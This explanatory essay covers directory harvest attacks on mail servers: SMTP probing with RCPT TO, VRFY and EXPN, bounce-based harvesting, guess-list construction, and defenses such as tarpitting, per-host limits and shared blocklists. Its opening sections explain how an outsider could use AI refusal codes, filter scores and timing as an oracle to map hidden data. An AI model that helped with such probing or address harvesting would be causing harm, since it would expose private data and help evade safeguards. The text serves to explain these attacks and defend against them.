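# Directory Harvest Attacks and AI Refusals: When a Rejection Reveals Hidden Data

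## What does it take for a rejection to reveal hidden data?

In a directory harvest attack, a program collects valid email addresses by writing to guessed addresses at a mail domain and keeping the ones the server does not reject. The attack works because a missing denial can tell you as much as a confirmation, which Clyman (2004), in *Understanding Directory Harvest Attacks*, calls a tenet of legal thrillers. Some AI refusals may also depend on data that outsiders cannot see, such as the texts a model learned from, records its maker tried to delete, a list of blocked names or a store of private documents. If so, an outsider might work out what that data contains by asking about many guesses and noting which ones the system refuses.

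Take a clerk who answers the phone at a private clinic. His employer forbids him to reveal who the patients are. A caller reads out names from the local phone book, and the clerk looks each one up. For some names he says "no such person". For others he says "I can't discuss that". He never confirms that anyone is a patient, so he has kept to the letter of his instructions, but he only uses the second reply when he has found a file. After enough calls the caller has a list of patients. (Had he said "I can't discuss that" to every name, the caller would have learned nothing.)

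The clerk is an *oracle*: a system whose responses let an outsider test guesses about data they cannot see. The data the outsider wants to map, here the names of the patients, is the *hidden set*. The guesses they test, here the phone book, are the *candidate list*. Mapping a hidden set this way takes four things:

1. Responses that differ with membership. The difference can lie in the wording, in an error code or in how long the reply takes. It does not matter whether anyone intended it as information.
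2. A good candidate list. The outsider can only find members they thought to ask about. The phone book works because most patients live nearby. No such list exists for a set of random 20-letter passwords.
3. Cheap queries. Each guess costs time, perhaps money, and some risk that the oracle's owner notices and cuts the outsider off.
4. Tolerable noise. The clerk may mishear a name, or refuse to discuss somebody who has no file.

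### How much noise is too much

Suppose the outsider treats one kind of response as a flag, meaning a sign that the candidate belongs to the hidden set. The true positive rate is the share of members that the test flags. The false positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Multiplying the number of members on the list by the true positive rate gives the correct flags, and multiplying the number of non-members by the false positive rate gives the mistaken ones. The ratio between them is the odds that a flagged candidate is a member:

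posterior odds = prior odds × (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate)

The prior odds are the ratio of members to non-members on the list before any testing. If a system refuses members and non-members at the same rate, the ratio of the two refusal rates is 1, and a refusal leaves the prior odds unchanged. Such a system can refuse very often without its refusals revealing who is a member.

Suppose 10,000 guesses include 200 members, so the prior odds are 200:9,800, or 1:49. A perfect signal flags exactly those 200. A test with a 90% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate flags 180 members, but it also flags 490 non-members because there are so many more of them. Only 27% of the 670 flagged guesses are members. The rule gives the same result, since a flag multiplies the odds by 18, from 1:49 to 18:49.

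A 27% chance of being right may be enough for a spammer, since a random guess from the same list is right only 2% of the time. Someone who wants to say that a particular person is a patient needs much better odds.

The candidate list matters as much as the signal. If the outsider runs the same test on a list in which half the names are members, about 95% of the flags are correct. On a list of 10,000 names with only two members, the outsider gets around 500 flags, and fewer than 1 in 200 of them are correct.

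An attacker can reduce false positives by testing every candidate twice and keeping only those flagged both times. If the errors on the two tests are independent, 81% of members and 0.25% of non-members pass. That leaves 162 members and about 25 non-members, so roughly 87% of the remaining candidates are members. Testing twice takes 20,000 queries in total and misses 18 more members than testing once.

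A second round helps less if its errors are not independent of the first round's. If the clerk refuses to discuss any local politician, patient or not, asking him again about the mayor will bring the same reply. If all the errors are like that, the figure stays at 27%. If half of the 490 mistaken flags have a fixed cause of this sort and the other errors are random, two rounds raise the figure to only about 39%, and further rounds will never remove the 245 names that the clerk always refuses to discuss.

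AI refusals often look systematic. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page for developers using Claude models, warns that sending a refused request to the same model again usually brings another refusal. Rewording the question should help if the wording set off the refusal, but much less if the subject did. An outsider can partly gauge the problem by testing candidates they know to be non-members and seeing which ones the system refuses anyway.

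### One candidate at a time, or many

So far the outsider has tested candidates one at a time. Some oracles also answer questions about groups, which can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 names is a member. Testing them individually takes about 512 questions on average. But if the oracle reveals whether the member is in a given group of 512 names, one question rules out half the list. The next rules out half of the remaining 512, and so on. Halving 1,024 ten times leaves one name, so ten yes-or-no questions always find the member.

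The saving in tests shrinks as members become more common. There are about 2 to the power 1,400 ways to pick 200 members from 10,000 candidates, and each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the possibilities. Even the best strategy therefore needs around 1,400 answers to be sure of finding all 200, though that is still only about a seventh of the 10,000 tests needed to check each candidate separately.

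Errors also do more damage when a question covers a group of candidates. An early wrong answer in a halving search sends the rest of the search into the wrong half, whereas a wrong answer about a single candidate affects only that candidate. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, all ten are right only about 60% of the time.

Not every oracle answers questions about many items at once, but an AI assistant that accepts free text may well do so. A user could test a whole store of documents by asking, "Do any of the files mention a lawsuit?"

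### Where an AI system can refuse

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to estimate which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. It writes by repeatedly choosing a next piece and adding it to the text. After this initial training, developers usually train the model further to behave as a helpful assistant, which includes declining some requests. The product people use typically also has filters that check what goes into and comes out of the model, and sometimes a search tool that fetches documents.

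A refusal can therefore arise in several places. Developers reach the models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another and get structured replies. As of late 2026, these replies often label a refusal with a code, so an outsider doesn't have to interpret prose to recognize it.

**An input filter's error.** A separate program, often a smaller model, checks the prompt and stops the request. Google's *Safety settings* describes a failed request with HTTP status 400, the web's general code for a bad request, plus a reason such as "safety", "jailbreak" or "blocklist". OpenAI returns errors as well. The codes in OpenAI's *Cancel a response* include "invalid_prompt", and OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a "cyber_policy" error for suspicious activity, which can also arrive in the middle of an answer.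 These filters make mistakes: a developer who posted such an error on OpenAI's forum in August 2025 gave the post the title *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?*

When a safety filter declines a request, Anthropic returns a successful response with status 200, no content and the stop reason "refusal", according to its *Refusals and fallback*. Another field usually gives the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio". Anthropic reserves status 400 for requests that fail its input and copyright validation.

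A **preset message** is stored text that the system shows in place of the model's answer, along the lines of "let's talk about something else". In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures and treated a refusal as preset if exactly the same text came back for many different figures. Preset messages often come from the company that built the app, and Anthropic advises developers to write friendly ones. A user may therefore see only a bland sentence where the developer sees a code and a category.

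**The model can write the refusal itself**, as it would any other text, without a filter stepping in. OpenAI puts safety refusals of this kind in a separate field called "refusal" and advertises that programs can now detect them. Anthropic returns them as ordinary text, and Google presumably does too, since its lists of codes cover only filters and technical faults. Noels and colleagues assume that error messages and preset messages come from moderation rules, and that these written refusals come from training. They also point out that a model chooses its words partly at random, so written refusals may appear on some attempts and not others. Asking the same question repeatedly can average out this noise.

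**An output filter can cut off an answer** after the model has started it. OpenAI marks the response as incomplete and gives "content_filter" as the reason. Anthropic ends the stream after some text, with the same "refusal" stop reason as before. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the company's cloud service deletes the text and reports a finish reason such as "SAFETY", "RECITATION" (the answer may have repeated existing text) or "SPII" (sensitive personal information).

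An **abstention** is a refusal that gives lack of information as its reason, such as "I don't know" or "I found nothing about that in your files". None of these lists of signals has a code for it, so the outsider has to read the text or have another model read it. Noels and colleagues used a second model, giving it each reply along with the person's Wikipedia page and asking whether the reply matched, did not match or was a refusal.

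### What the signals are worth to an outsider

A rejection code can be precise without leaking hidden data. When a filter blocks a question about making a pathogen and labels it "bio", the label depends on the question, which the outsider wrote. The label may reveal something about how the filter works, but it does not expose any stored record.

Two of the codes in Google's error list look more promising for a harvester. "Blocklist" means that the request matched a list of prohibited terms. "Recitation" covers copyright restrictions and presumably requires some comparison with existing text. Both responses depend on a collection that somebody else holds, just as the clerk's second reply depended on his filing cabinet.

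It also helps the outsider to know whether the filter blocked the prompt or the answer. Google's cloud service reports the two in different fields. The outsider already has the words that triggered a blocked prompt, but a blocked answer depends on the model's output, which could include something the outsider does not know.

Some signals give more than a yes or no. If a developer has switched on Google's adjustable filters, a blocked answer can come with numerical scores for the probability and severity of each type of harm. An outsider can use the scores to see that one candidate came closer to the threshold than another, even when the filter treated both alike. These filters are off by default for recent Gemini models, and the service returns no scores while they are off. A pause can also show that a check took place, because OpenAI may hold back a streamed answer while it runs extra checks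 on a user it suspects of breaking its rules. But the pause depends partly on the user, so it would be a poor guide to any one candidate.

The companies discourage some queries. Anthropic charges for certain refusals even when the model has written nothing, which it says is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to bypass its safeguards. The charge applies to refusals involving biology, help with building competing AI models, and attempts to extract a model's reasoning. In other categories, refusals are free if the model has written nothing, though every request counts against the customer's rate limit. OpenAI goes further with accounts that repeatedly send high-risk requests. It returns errors, sends a warning and, usually after seven days, ends the organization's access to the model.

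These measures target dangerous subjects. A harvester who asks about 10,000 ordinary names or book titles would probably not trigger them, and would mainly face rate limits and the normal price of each query.

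## How did spammers use bounces and blank messages to find valid addresses?

Spammers could uncover a mail server's hidden set of valid addresses by guessing, because many servers replied differently depending on whether a mailbox existed. People's names made good guesses, and each guess took only one short line of text. The results were unreliable mainly because some servers accepted mail for any name. Those servers often sent a failure notice later, which gave spammers another way to harvest addresses, using blank messages.

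### One session, command by command

SMTP, the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol, defines the commands and replies that mail servers use to exchange messages. The sending machine, or client, issues a command, and the receiving machine, or server, answers with a three-digit code and usually a few words of text. Codes that start with 2 mean success, and codes that start with 5 mean permanent failure.

The standard itself, Klensin (2008), in *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*, includes a sample session in which Smith writes to Jones, Green and Brown at another organization. Green has no mailbox there. With the addresses shortened to surnames, the session runs like this:

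| Client's command | Server's reply | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| EHLO | 250 | The client gives its own name, and the server lists the optional features it supports |
| MAIL FROM Smith | 250 OK | A new message begins, and any failure notice will go to Smith |
| RCPT TO Jones | 250 OK | The server accepts Jones as a recipient |
| RCPT TO Green | 550 No such user here | The server rejects Green |
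| RCPT TO Brown | 250 OK | The server accepts Brown |
| DATA | 354 | The server waits for the text of the message |
| The text, then a line with only a full stop | 250 OK | The server takes responsibility for delivery |
| QUIT | 221 | The connection closes |

Spammers could use the SMTP command RCPT TO to test addresses, because the server responds to each recipient separately, before it receives any of the message.

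In Klensin's next example, the client opens the session in the same way and gets a 250 for Jones and a 550 for Green. It then sends RSET, which cancels the message, and quits. The replies have confirmed one address and ruled out another, and Jones has received nothing. The standard presents this as a cancelled delivery, but a harvesting program can do the same thing with a list of guesses.

The harvester doesn't need a real return address. The address after MAIL FROM is only where the server sends failure notices later. The server sends its 250 and 550 replies over the open connection, so the harvester can read them even if the sender address is fake.

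This part of email is old and stable. *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2025), a revised version of the standard, leaves most of the protocol's early features unchanged.

Neither reply is completely reliable, though. Servers also use 550 to reject mail for policy reasons, so a harvester that a server has blocked may get a 550 for a real mailbox. A 250 after RCPT TO means only that the server will take the message for now. Some servers don't check the recipient until the message text has arrived, so they return a 250 for every name. A harvester can easily detect such a server by first trying a long random string of letters. If the server accepts it, a 250 from that server is no evidence that a mailbox exists.

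### The commands built for checking addresses

SMTP also has two commands for looking up addresses. VRFY, short for "verify", takes a user's name and returns the mailbox, sometimes with the person's full name. In Klensin's example, a query for "Crispin" returns Mark Crispin's name and address. If a name could match several mailboxes, the server may list them all. One sample reply lists mailboxes for Joe, Harry and Melvin Smith, including "dweep" for Melvin. EXPN, short for "expand", takes the name of a mailing list and returns the addresses on it.

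These commands are much more useful to a harvester than a yes-or-no answer to a guess, because they can reveal addresses the harvester had never thought of. Nobody would guess "dweep" from "Melvin Smith", and a single EXPN can return a whole list of addresses. Klensin notes that spammers used EXPN more as mailing list operators found other ways to protect their lists.

A site can switch off both VRFY and EXPN, but the standard limits how the server may reply instead. It must not answer VRFY with a 250 unless it has verified the address, and it must not answer 550 to every name. The correct reply is 252, which neither confirms nor denies that the address exists, so an outsider learns nothing from a server that gives it for every name. Spam Resource's 2007 post *Whatever happened to VRFY?* quotes earlier anti-spam guidance that recommended 252 as the default for VRFY and advised sites to leave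 EXPN off. By 2007, most internet providers blocked both.

Turning off VRFY helped less than it might seem, because RCPT TO still worked, and a site can't receive mail without it. Klensin says that in many cases a client can use RCPT TO to get the same information, and is noncommittal about whether turning VRFY off adds any real security. Spam Resource describes spammers sending one RCPT TO after another as a substitute for VRFY.

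Switching VRFY off clearly helps on one kind of server, which doesn't check recipients until it has received the message text. On such a server, RCPT TO may not reveal whether an address is valid. VRFY is supposed to make a serious attempt to find out, so leaving it on would reveal that information.

### Rejected at once, or returned later

If a server accepts a message but then can't deliver it, it has to notify the sender by sending a bounce, a separate message to the address that the client gave after MAIL FROM.

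Large organizations produced many bounces because of how they routed their mail. Frei, Silvestri and Ollmann (2004) describe a typical setup in *Mail Non-Delivery Notice Attacks*. A gateway receives all mail from the internet, perhaps to scan it for viruses, and passes it to an internal server. The gateway often has no list of users, so it accepts mail for every name at the domain. Only the internal server detects that a mailbox doesn't exist, and by then the original connection may have closed.

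To harvest addresses through bounces, a spammer sends a message to every guessed address, removes from the list those that bounce, and keeps the rest. iTnews' *Email directory harvest attacks rise 30 percent* describes directory harvest attacks this way. The spammer needs a return address whose mail they can read, because the bounces are sent there.

To measure how many servers sent bounces, Frei and colleagues compiled 12,451 domains and sent each target server one message addressed to six invented recipients. About 60% of the servers (7,458) sent back at least one bounce, so they must have accepted at least one recipient who did not exist. The paper's higher figure of 73.5% is the number of bounces divided by the number of servers, and some servers sent several. The domains were mostly .com and Swiss ones, so the sample may not represent the internet of the time, but a second test gave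 a similar result, with 414 of 730 servers belonging to Fortune 500 companies sending bounces.

So at more than half of the servers in these tests, a 250 after RCPT TO was probably of little use to a harvester. Some of the remaining servers may have accepted messages to bad names and discarded them without sending a bounce, rather than rejecting the names during the session.

Silent disposal makes harvesting through bounces less reliable. An in-session 550 is a definite answer that arrives almost at once. A spammer who relies on bounces has to treat an address as valid when no bounce arrives, but the server may have discarded the message, or the bounce may have been lost or not sent yet. Suppose 200 of 10,000 guesses are valid and 10% of the bounces for the invalid ones never arrive. The spammer keeps the 200 valid addresses along with 980 invalid ones, so only about 17% of the resulting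 list is valid, which is still much better than the 2% in the original guesses.

One advantage of bounces is that a single message can test many guesses. Some servers list all the failed recipients in one notice, and others send a notice for each. When Frei and colleagues sent 105 messages with 1,000 invented recipients each to servers they already knew to send multiple bounces, they got 81,768 notices back. They were concerned that an attacker could use such servers to flood an innocent person's mailbox, but a harvester could use them too, and would get hundreds of answers for each message sent. A harvester could also track the results as they did, by giving each server its own return address so that the mailbox in which a bounce landed identified the server it came from.

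To collect bounces, a spammer has to maintain working mailboxes, which other people can trace or shut down. Many spammers preferred to forge the sender. Frei and colleagues began their research because, from late 2002, their own servers kept receiving sudden floods of bounces for accounts that had never existed. They concluded that spammers were putting their domains in the return addresses. A spammer who does that learns nothing from the bounces, because they go to somebody else. This suggests that in-session harvesting was the more common method, but the evidence is weak because those spammers may have been advertising rather than looking for addresses.

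### Where a blank message helps

When a server checks recipients at RCPT TO, the harvester doesn't need to send even a blank message, because the server accepts or rejects the address before any message text is sent. The owner of the address sees nothing, and the first sign of trouble may be the spam that follows. Clyman uses this to explain how a brand-new email account can start to receive spam within hours, even if its owner has never given the address to anyone.

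A blank message is useful when the server must receive a message before it reveals whether an address is valid. This is mainly the case when the server reports invalid addresses through bounces. It is also the case when the server waits for the end of the text and then sends a 550 rejection while the client is still connected. Klensin discourages this second practice because a single code at the end doesn't identify which of several recipients failed. A harvester can avoid this problem by putting only one guess in each message.

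In both cases the spammer only cares whether delivery succeeds, and an empty message has some advantages over an advertisement:

- It is smaller, and so is the bounce. Many servers return a full copy of the original, attachments included. The first round of test messages from Frei and colleagues came to about 100 megabytes, and the bounces came to about 120.
- There is no advertisement for a spam filter to recognize. This affects accuracy as well as delivery. If a filter quietly deletes the message, no bounce comes back, and the spammer wrongly records a dead address as live.

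However, a filter might well flag an empty message as suspicious. According to *Directory Harvest Attack (DHA)*, a page by the email security company Libraesva, spammers send a short phrase such as "hello" to avoid setting off a filter, and save the advertisement for a later mailing to the valid addresses. Libraesva offers no evidence for this claim, which appears in nearly the same words on other reference pages, so the pages probably share an origin.

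Under the SMTP standard, a server can reject a recipient before it receives any text, and bounces go to the stated sender. Experiments by Frei and colleagues confirm that many servers accepted mail for invented names and sent bounces afterwards. A blank message would therefore work as a probe. It is much less certain how often spammers sent blank messages for this purpose, or whether they preferred to write "hello".

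A blank message can have causes other than address harvesting. A spam program might have failed to fill in its template, or a filter might have removed an attachment that contained the whole advertisement. An ordinary-looking advertisement can also serve as a probe, since a spammer could send it to every guessed address and note which copies bounce.

Some spammers seemed to work in two stages. *Email Address Harvest Techniques*, McLean's slides for a US Federal Trade Commission spam forum, shows a directory harvest attack on an organization, followed by the spam. McLean was head of marketing at Postini, a company that filtered email for businesses.

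### How spammers chose their guesses

The crudest approach is to try every possible name. Each character can be any of 36 letters and digits, so there are about 2.8 trillion (36^8) eight-character names. A harvester testing 1,000 a second would need around 89 years to try them all at one domain. Trying all of the roughly 60 million five-character names would take only about 17 hours, but many people's addresses are longer than that.

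People don't choose addresses at random, however, and companies usually follow a format. John Doe might be "jdoe" at one company and "johnd" or "johndoe" at another. Someone who knows the format only has to supply the names. A single published address, such as a press officer's, often reveals the format.

In a post about guessing login names, the security company Rapid7 (2016) found that the most common pattern was a first initial plus a surname. Combining 26 initials with every surname that occurs more than 100 times in the 2000 US census gives 3,943,472 candidates, about 700,000 times fewer than all eight-character strings. Trying them all at 1,000 guesses a second would take a little over an hour. The same pattern works for email, and Avaya's *Directory Harvest Attack (DHA)*, a product manual updated in September 2026, still describes attackers using it. McLean's slides show a program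 building guesses from a short list of names (Bill, Steve, Gates, Smith, Levy and Chung). The server rejects "bill" with a 550, but "bgates" goes on the list of valid addresses.

The order of the guesses also matters. The census file ranks surnames by how common they are, so an attacker can start at the top and stop at any point. The general rule for passwords, given by Malone, Maher and colleagues (2017) in *Guesswork and Passwords*, is to guess from the most likely to the least likely. This order minimizes the average number of guesses needed, which is the sum of *i* × P(i), where P(i) is the probability that the *i*th guess is right. Unlike a password guesser, who stops at the first success, a harvester wants as many successes as possible from a limited number of tries. The same order is best at a single domain, but the harvester also has to decide when to move to another.

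In *Efficient Directory Harvest Attacks and Countermeasures*, Bencsáth and Vajda (2007) developed a method for choosing how large a word list an attacker with limited resources should use, and proved that the method is optimal.

A simplified example shows why the size of the list matters. Suppose an attacker can afford 10,100 guesses and has two targets, one company with 10,000 employees and another with 100. Both use the same address format. The most common address name belongs to 1% of people, the next to half as many, the one after that to a third as many, and so on down the list. If a share *f* of people have a given name, and a company's *n* employees are a random sample, the chance that at least one of them has it is

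1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

For the 100th name on the list, the chance is about 63% at the large company but only 1% at the small one. At the large company, it doesn't fall to 1% until the 10,000th name. The attacker should therefore try 10,000 names at the large company and 100 at the small one. The next guess is then about equally likely to succeed at either, so moving guesses from one to the other would gain nothing.

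On these assumptions the attacker finds about 507 addresses. Splitting the guesses evenly, with 5,050 names for each company, would find about 443, with four more at the small company and 68 fewer at the large one. If the attacker has no fixed number of guesses but pays for each one, it makes sense to continue as long as the chance of success multiplied by the value of an address exceeds the cost of a guess.

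Real attackers would have had to estimate these probabilities, which vary by location, so targeting a firm in Seoul would require a different list from targeting one in Ohio. They also faced defenses that the example ignores. Some providers counted failed RCPT TO commands and blocked the sender after too many.

### How common the attacks were

Most of the numbers from the period come from Postini, which handled a great deal of mail. But it also sold protection against these attacks, so it had a reason to make them look serious, and its customers were not a random sample of companies.

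McLean's slides, whose data run to the end of 2002, describe directory harvest attacks as a change from how spammers worked before 2002, when they collected addresses from websites and newsgroups. A 24-hour snapshot shows 19,300 attacks with 16 million delivery attempts, or roughly 830 per attack. Postini processed 40 million messages in the same period. Clyman reports Postini's claim that attacks rose by 250% in 2003 and made up as much as a quarter of daily requests at some servers.

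In 2004, the average company faced 150 attacks a day with about 250 invalid delivery attempts in each, or 37,500 invalid attempts a day, according to InternetNews' *Postini*. Government Technology reports that Postini protected its customers from more than 164 million attacks that year and blocked more than 38 billion invalid attempts. The two sets of figures are reasonably consistent. The yearly totals work out to about 230 invalid attempts per attack and, spread over the roughly 4,200 customers that InternetNews mentions, about 107 attacks a day for each customer. That is below 150, but it would make sense if Postini had gained customers during the year.

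The growth since the earlier snapshot is harder to interpret. Attacks per day rose about 23-fold, but delivery attempts rose only about 6.5-fold. Attacks may have become shorter, or Postini may have changed what it counted as one attack. Its customer base also grew about fourfold, from a little over 1,000, so much of the increase in attempts could be due to Postini having more customers.

These are also mostly counts of failed guesses, so they measure how much work the attacks made for mail servers, not how many addresses the spammers found. But 250 wrong guesses is tiny next to a list of 3.9 million initials and surnames. Even at 37,500 guesses a day, trying the whole list at one company would take about 15 weeks. The attackers either spread long lists over many short attacks or, more efficiently, tried only the most common names before moving on.

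## How did mail servers defend themselves, and at what cost?

The clinic's clerk could have protected the patients by giving every caller the same reply, but a mail server that did this would mislead honest senders. Someone who mistypes a colleague's address needs to learn that the message wasn't delivered, and a harvester can use the same rejection to work out which addresses exist. Administrators could either hide this information from everyone, or keep providing it and make it slow and difficult to check thousands of addresses.

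### The duty to report a failure

When a server replies 250 after receiving the text of a message, it takes on what Klensin calls "a serious responsibility". It must store the message safely enough to survive a crash, and then deliver it, pass it on or notify the sender that delivery failed. The failure notice has a blank return address, and no server may send a failure notice to a blank address. This prevents two servers from sending each other failure notices forever.

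A server that rejects a bad address during the session avoids this work because it never accepted the message, so the sending server has to notify its own user. ExchangeInbox, a website about Microsoft's Exchange mail software, calls this "very handy" but warns administrators that it increases their exposure to harvesting.

In the 2025 revision of the standard, Klensin concedes that the duty may no longer always be practical. Spam vastly outnumbers wanted mail at many servers, and accepting a message can confirm to a spammer that an address works. A server may therefore drop some mail without telling anyone, though Klensin strongly discourages this.

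This revision does not seem to be in force yet. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) sets many of the internet's technical standards. In spring 2026, its *Revision of core Email specifications (emailcore)* listed the new SMTP text as approved and queued for publication, but held up by another document that the text cites. That document is probably the companion guide, *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols* (Klensin and Murchison, 2026). In early November 2026, the guide was in the same queue, pending input from its authors, and still cited the new SMTP text as a draft. Until the revision is published, the standard remains the 2008 edition, which imposes the same basic duty to deliver or report.

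### Accepting mail for every name

A server that accepts mail for every recipient and bounces the failures later only delays the harvester's answer. If the spammer has forged the return address, the bounces go to a stranger as unwanted mail, which administrators call backscatter. If a spammer sends 10,000 guesses from a stranger's address and 200 are valid, the stranger could receive 9,800 failure notices.

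An attacker may also do this on purpose, as Frei and colleagues feared. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *CoordMail* that an attacker can get about 100-fold amplification by reflecting mail off a single server. Microsoft's hosted email service includes a backscatter filter, so the organizations that receive the bounces now bear part of the burden of a defense that others chose. For mail with hostile content, Klensin advises against sending a bounce unless the server's operator can be confident that it will reach someone who can use it.

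The server could instead accept every message and silently discard those it can't deliver. The harvester then can't tell valid addresses from invalid ones, because both get a 250 reply and neither produces a bounce. But a customer who mistypes one letter of an address will believe that the company has received the order. Klensin calls silent dropping "extremely dangerous" because people would stop trusting email if it became common, and would reserve it for messages that are almost certainly fraudulent or harmful, which excludes an order sent to a misspelled address.

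Silence about which addresses exist works only if it is uniform. An automatic out-of-office reply would reveal a real mailbox even if the server otherwise never responded. Klensin and Murchison describe a similar leak in the delivery records that servers add to a message. Some mail systems include the recipient's address in the record if there is only one recipient, and leave it out if there are several. A reader who finds it missing can infer that somebody else received a copy, possibly a blind one.

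Hiding the addresses doesn't stop the spam. A spammer who can't tell which 200 of the 10,000 guesses are valid can still send the advertisement to all of them. The spammer doesn't get a clean list to reuse or sell, but the server has to process 50 messages for each one that reaches a person.

Some organizations accept mail for every name and put messages that match no real address in a shared mailbox, where an employee can retrieve the misaddressed ones. This loses no mail, but the employee has to sort through the spam sent to invented names.

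Accepting every name is still fairly common. Lebda (2026), in *The Inbox Infrastructure Report 2026*, probed 239,431 domains with a nonexistent address, and 20% accepted it. The rate was 33% for domains using Google's business email service and 18% for those using Microsoft's. Lebda's company, BounceZero, checks lists of addresses for marketers, so the sample comes from commercial mailing lists, not the internet at large. The test also doesn't show what each domain did with the mail after accepting it. Lebda acknowledges that SMTP probing is useless at domains that accept every name. At the other 80%, the harvester's basic test apparently still works, and BounceZero's business partly depends on it.

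### Slowing down the guesser

Most of the other defenses keep the accurate 550 rejection and try to limit how many any one person can collect. The gentlest is tarpitting, which means pausing before each rejection. Microsoft's Exchange servers need it because looking up each recipient and reporting the result creates "an ideal environment" for directory harvesting, according to Microsoft's *Understanding Recipient Filtering*.

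Exchange waits five seconds by default before it returns "User unknown". Without this delay, an attacker making 1,000 guesses a second could test 10,000 names in ten seconds. If 9,800 of those names are invalid, the delay makes the same list take about 13.6 hours over one connection. Microsoft's *Recipient filtering on Edge Transport servers in Exchange Server* states only that the delay makes harvesting harder and less cost-effective.

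An attacker can open many connections at once, since waiting takes almost no computing power. Ten connections cut the 13.6 hours to about 80 minutes. The pause itself can also reveal which names are valid. If valid names get an immediate 250 and invalid ones get five seconds of silence, a harvester can hang up after one second and count the name as invalid. Using one connection at a time, this takes less than three hours, plus the time needed to reconnect.

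An administrator could set a longer pause, up to ten minutes, but Microsoft's *Recipient filtering on Edge Transport servers* warns that too long a pause could disrupt ordinary mail and recommends small increases, such as from five seconds to ten. A person who mistypes one address will hardly notice a pause of five or ten seconds. But five-second pauses would delay a newsletter with 1,000 dead addresses at one company by 83 minutes, and the company's server would have to keep the connection open throughout.

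### Counting the failures

A server can also disconnect a client that names too many invalid recipients. In the revised standard, Klensin says it would be "reasonable" to close the connection after an appropriate number of 550 replies if most or all of a large batch of recipients are invalid, but the standard does not specify that number. Disconnecting is a weak defense on its own because the harvester can reconnect and continue.

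The server therefore needs to keep track of the client between connections, usually by its IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. Cisco describes such a limit in a support note for its email security appliance, which filters a company's incoming mail. The example settings allow each remote host 25 invalid recipients an hour. The count includes both names that the appliance rejects during the session and names that it accepts and bounces later, so a harvester can't avoid the limit by waiting for bounces.

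Once a host reaches the limit, the appliance either drops the connection or returns an error code, normally 550. The error probably applies to every further recipient. If so, the harvester gets the same 550 for real and invented names and may cross real addresses off the list. A careful harvester can detect this by occasionally testing an address it knows to be valid.

At 25 wrong guesses an hour, one machine would need 392 hours, or a little over 16 days, to try the 9,800 invalid names. This limit slows an attacker much more than a five-second pause does, and opening more connections from the same machine doesn't help.

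However, an honest sender with an old mailing list can also exceed the limit. Suppose a trade magazine writes to 1,000 subscribers at a large company and 3% of them have left. 30 of the addresses are then invalid, and some of the other 970 subscribers may not get their copy on time. Large email providers can exceed the limit too, because thousands of unrelated customers may send mail through one machine. In a post on Cisco's support forum from around the start of 2008, *Warning &lt;Directory Harvest Attack Prevention&gt;*, an administrator who had set the limit at 10 an hour asked how to stop the attacks without losing real mail, and was considering either blocking the offending machines altogether or removing the limit.

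### Spreading the guesses over many machines

By the mid-2000s, attackers were getting around per-host limits with botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers controlled remotely. Brennan (2005), in *Re: dictionary attacks looking for a valid user*, described such attacks at Columbia University. Several hundred Windows PCs would work through a list of names in roughly alphabetical order over many hours, each testing or writing to only five to ten addresses. Brennan thought the attackers kept the number that low to evade real-time counts for each host, and even daily reports.

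An attacker can largely avoid these limits by dividing the work among many machines. If 400 machines share the 9,800 invalid names, each tests about 25, so almost all of the work fits within one hour's allowance under Cisco's example settings. A five-second pause before each rejection adds only about two minutes, because the machines wait at the same time. With 1,000 machines, none has to test more than ten names.

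If a server limits each machine to *L* wrong guesses an hour, an attacker with *m* machines can make *m* × *L*. Halving the limit means the attacker needs twice as many machines to keep up the same rate, which may cost very little if the machines are hijacked. But it also catches more honest senders, who can't spread their mail over a botnet.

Brennan had reduced the problem with a setting that throttled connections after two bad recipients. It relied on hijacked PCs giving up when a server turned them away, whereas a proper mail server queues the message and tries again. His logs had recently begun to show hijacked PCs retrying too. Vamsoft's *DHA Protection Test*, the manual for a spam filter, describes most harvesting attacks as widely distributed and does not guarantee that its test will detect them all. I have found no measurement of how much these limits reduced the number of addresses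 harvesters found.

### Pooling reports between servers

Mail servers that share data may be able to detect a botnet that stays under each server's limit. Bencsáth and Vajda built a defense on this idea. Each participating server reports possible attack events to a central server that they all trust. The central server analyzes the reports to compile a list of attackers, and a small program at each site filters out all email from the machines on the list. Bencsáth and Vajda tried a prototype on working mail systems and judged the approach viable.

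Suppose a hijacked PC tests ten names at each of 100 companies, and all of them fail. Each company records only ten failures, which could come from an old mailing list, while the central server records 1,000. Pooling these counts helps much less if the attacker wants only one company's addresses and uses each PC once, because the other companies have no failures to add. The attacker has also finished with each PC by the time it appears on the blocklist.

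The participants also have to trust the list, since one mistaken entry can cut a sender off from all of them. An attacker could exploit this, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show in *HADES Attack*, a study of the shared blocklists of spam sources that mail servers check before accepting a message. Many servers name the blocklist when they reject a message, so the researchers searched 190 million bounces received by a Chinese email provider to find out who used these lists. Of the 100 domains that received the most mail, 53 used a blocklist.

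Many of these blocklists rely on spamtraps, which are addresses that nobody uses or publishes. Only someone who sends mail blindly should write to one, so the operator lists any machine that does. The traps work only while they stay secret, so they are a hidden set too. Li and colleagues mapped part of it by drawing up a list of likely traps, writing to them from their own test servers and checking whether those servers appeared on a blocklist. They identified 140,449 domains that led to the traps of a single operator, Spamhaus.

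Someone who knows a spam trap's address can get an innocent mail server blocklisted by entering that address in a newsletter or password-reset form run by the server's owner. The server then sends a message to the trap and looks like a spammer. Li and colleagues got their test servers onto 14 operators' blocklists. The entries took between three minutes and 24 hours to appear and lasted seven to 30 days. Bencsáth and Vajda's system might have a similar weakness, since an attacker could use the same forms to make an innocent server send mail to many invalid addresses.

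Large email providers can now do some of this pooling internally because they handle mail for many organizations. Microsoft's hosted service slows down machines that send many messages in a short time and blocks those with a bad reputation. It still rejects mail for unknown recipients at the edge of its network (Microsoft, *Use Directory-Based Edge Blocking to reject messages sent to invalid recipients*).

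### The same problem at WhatsApp

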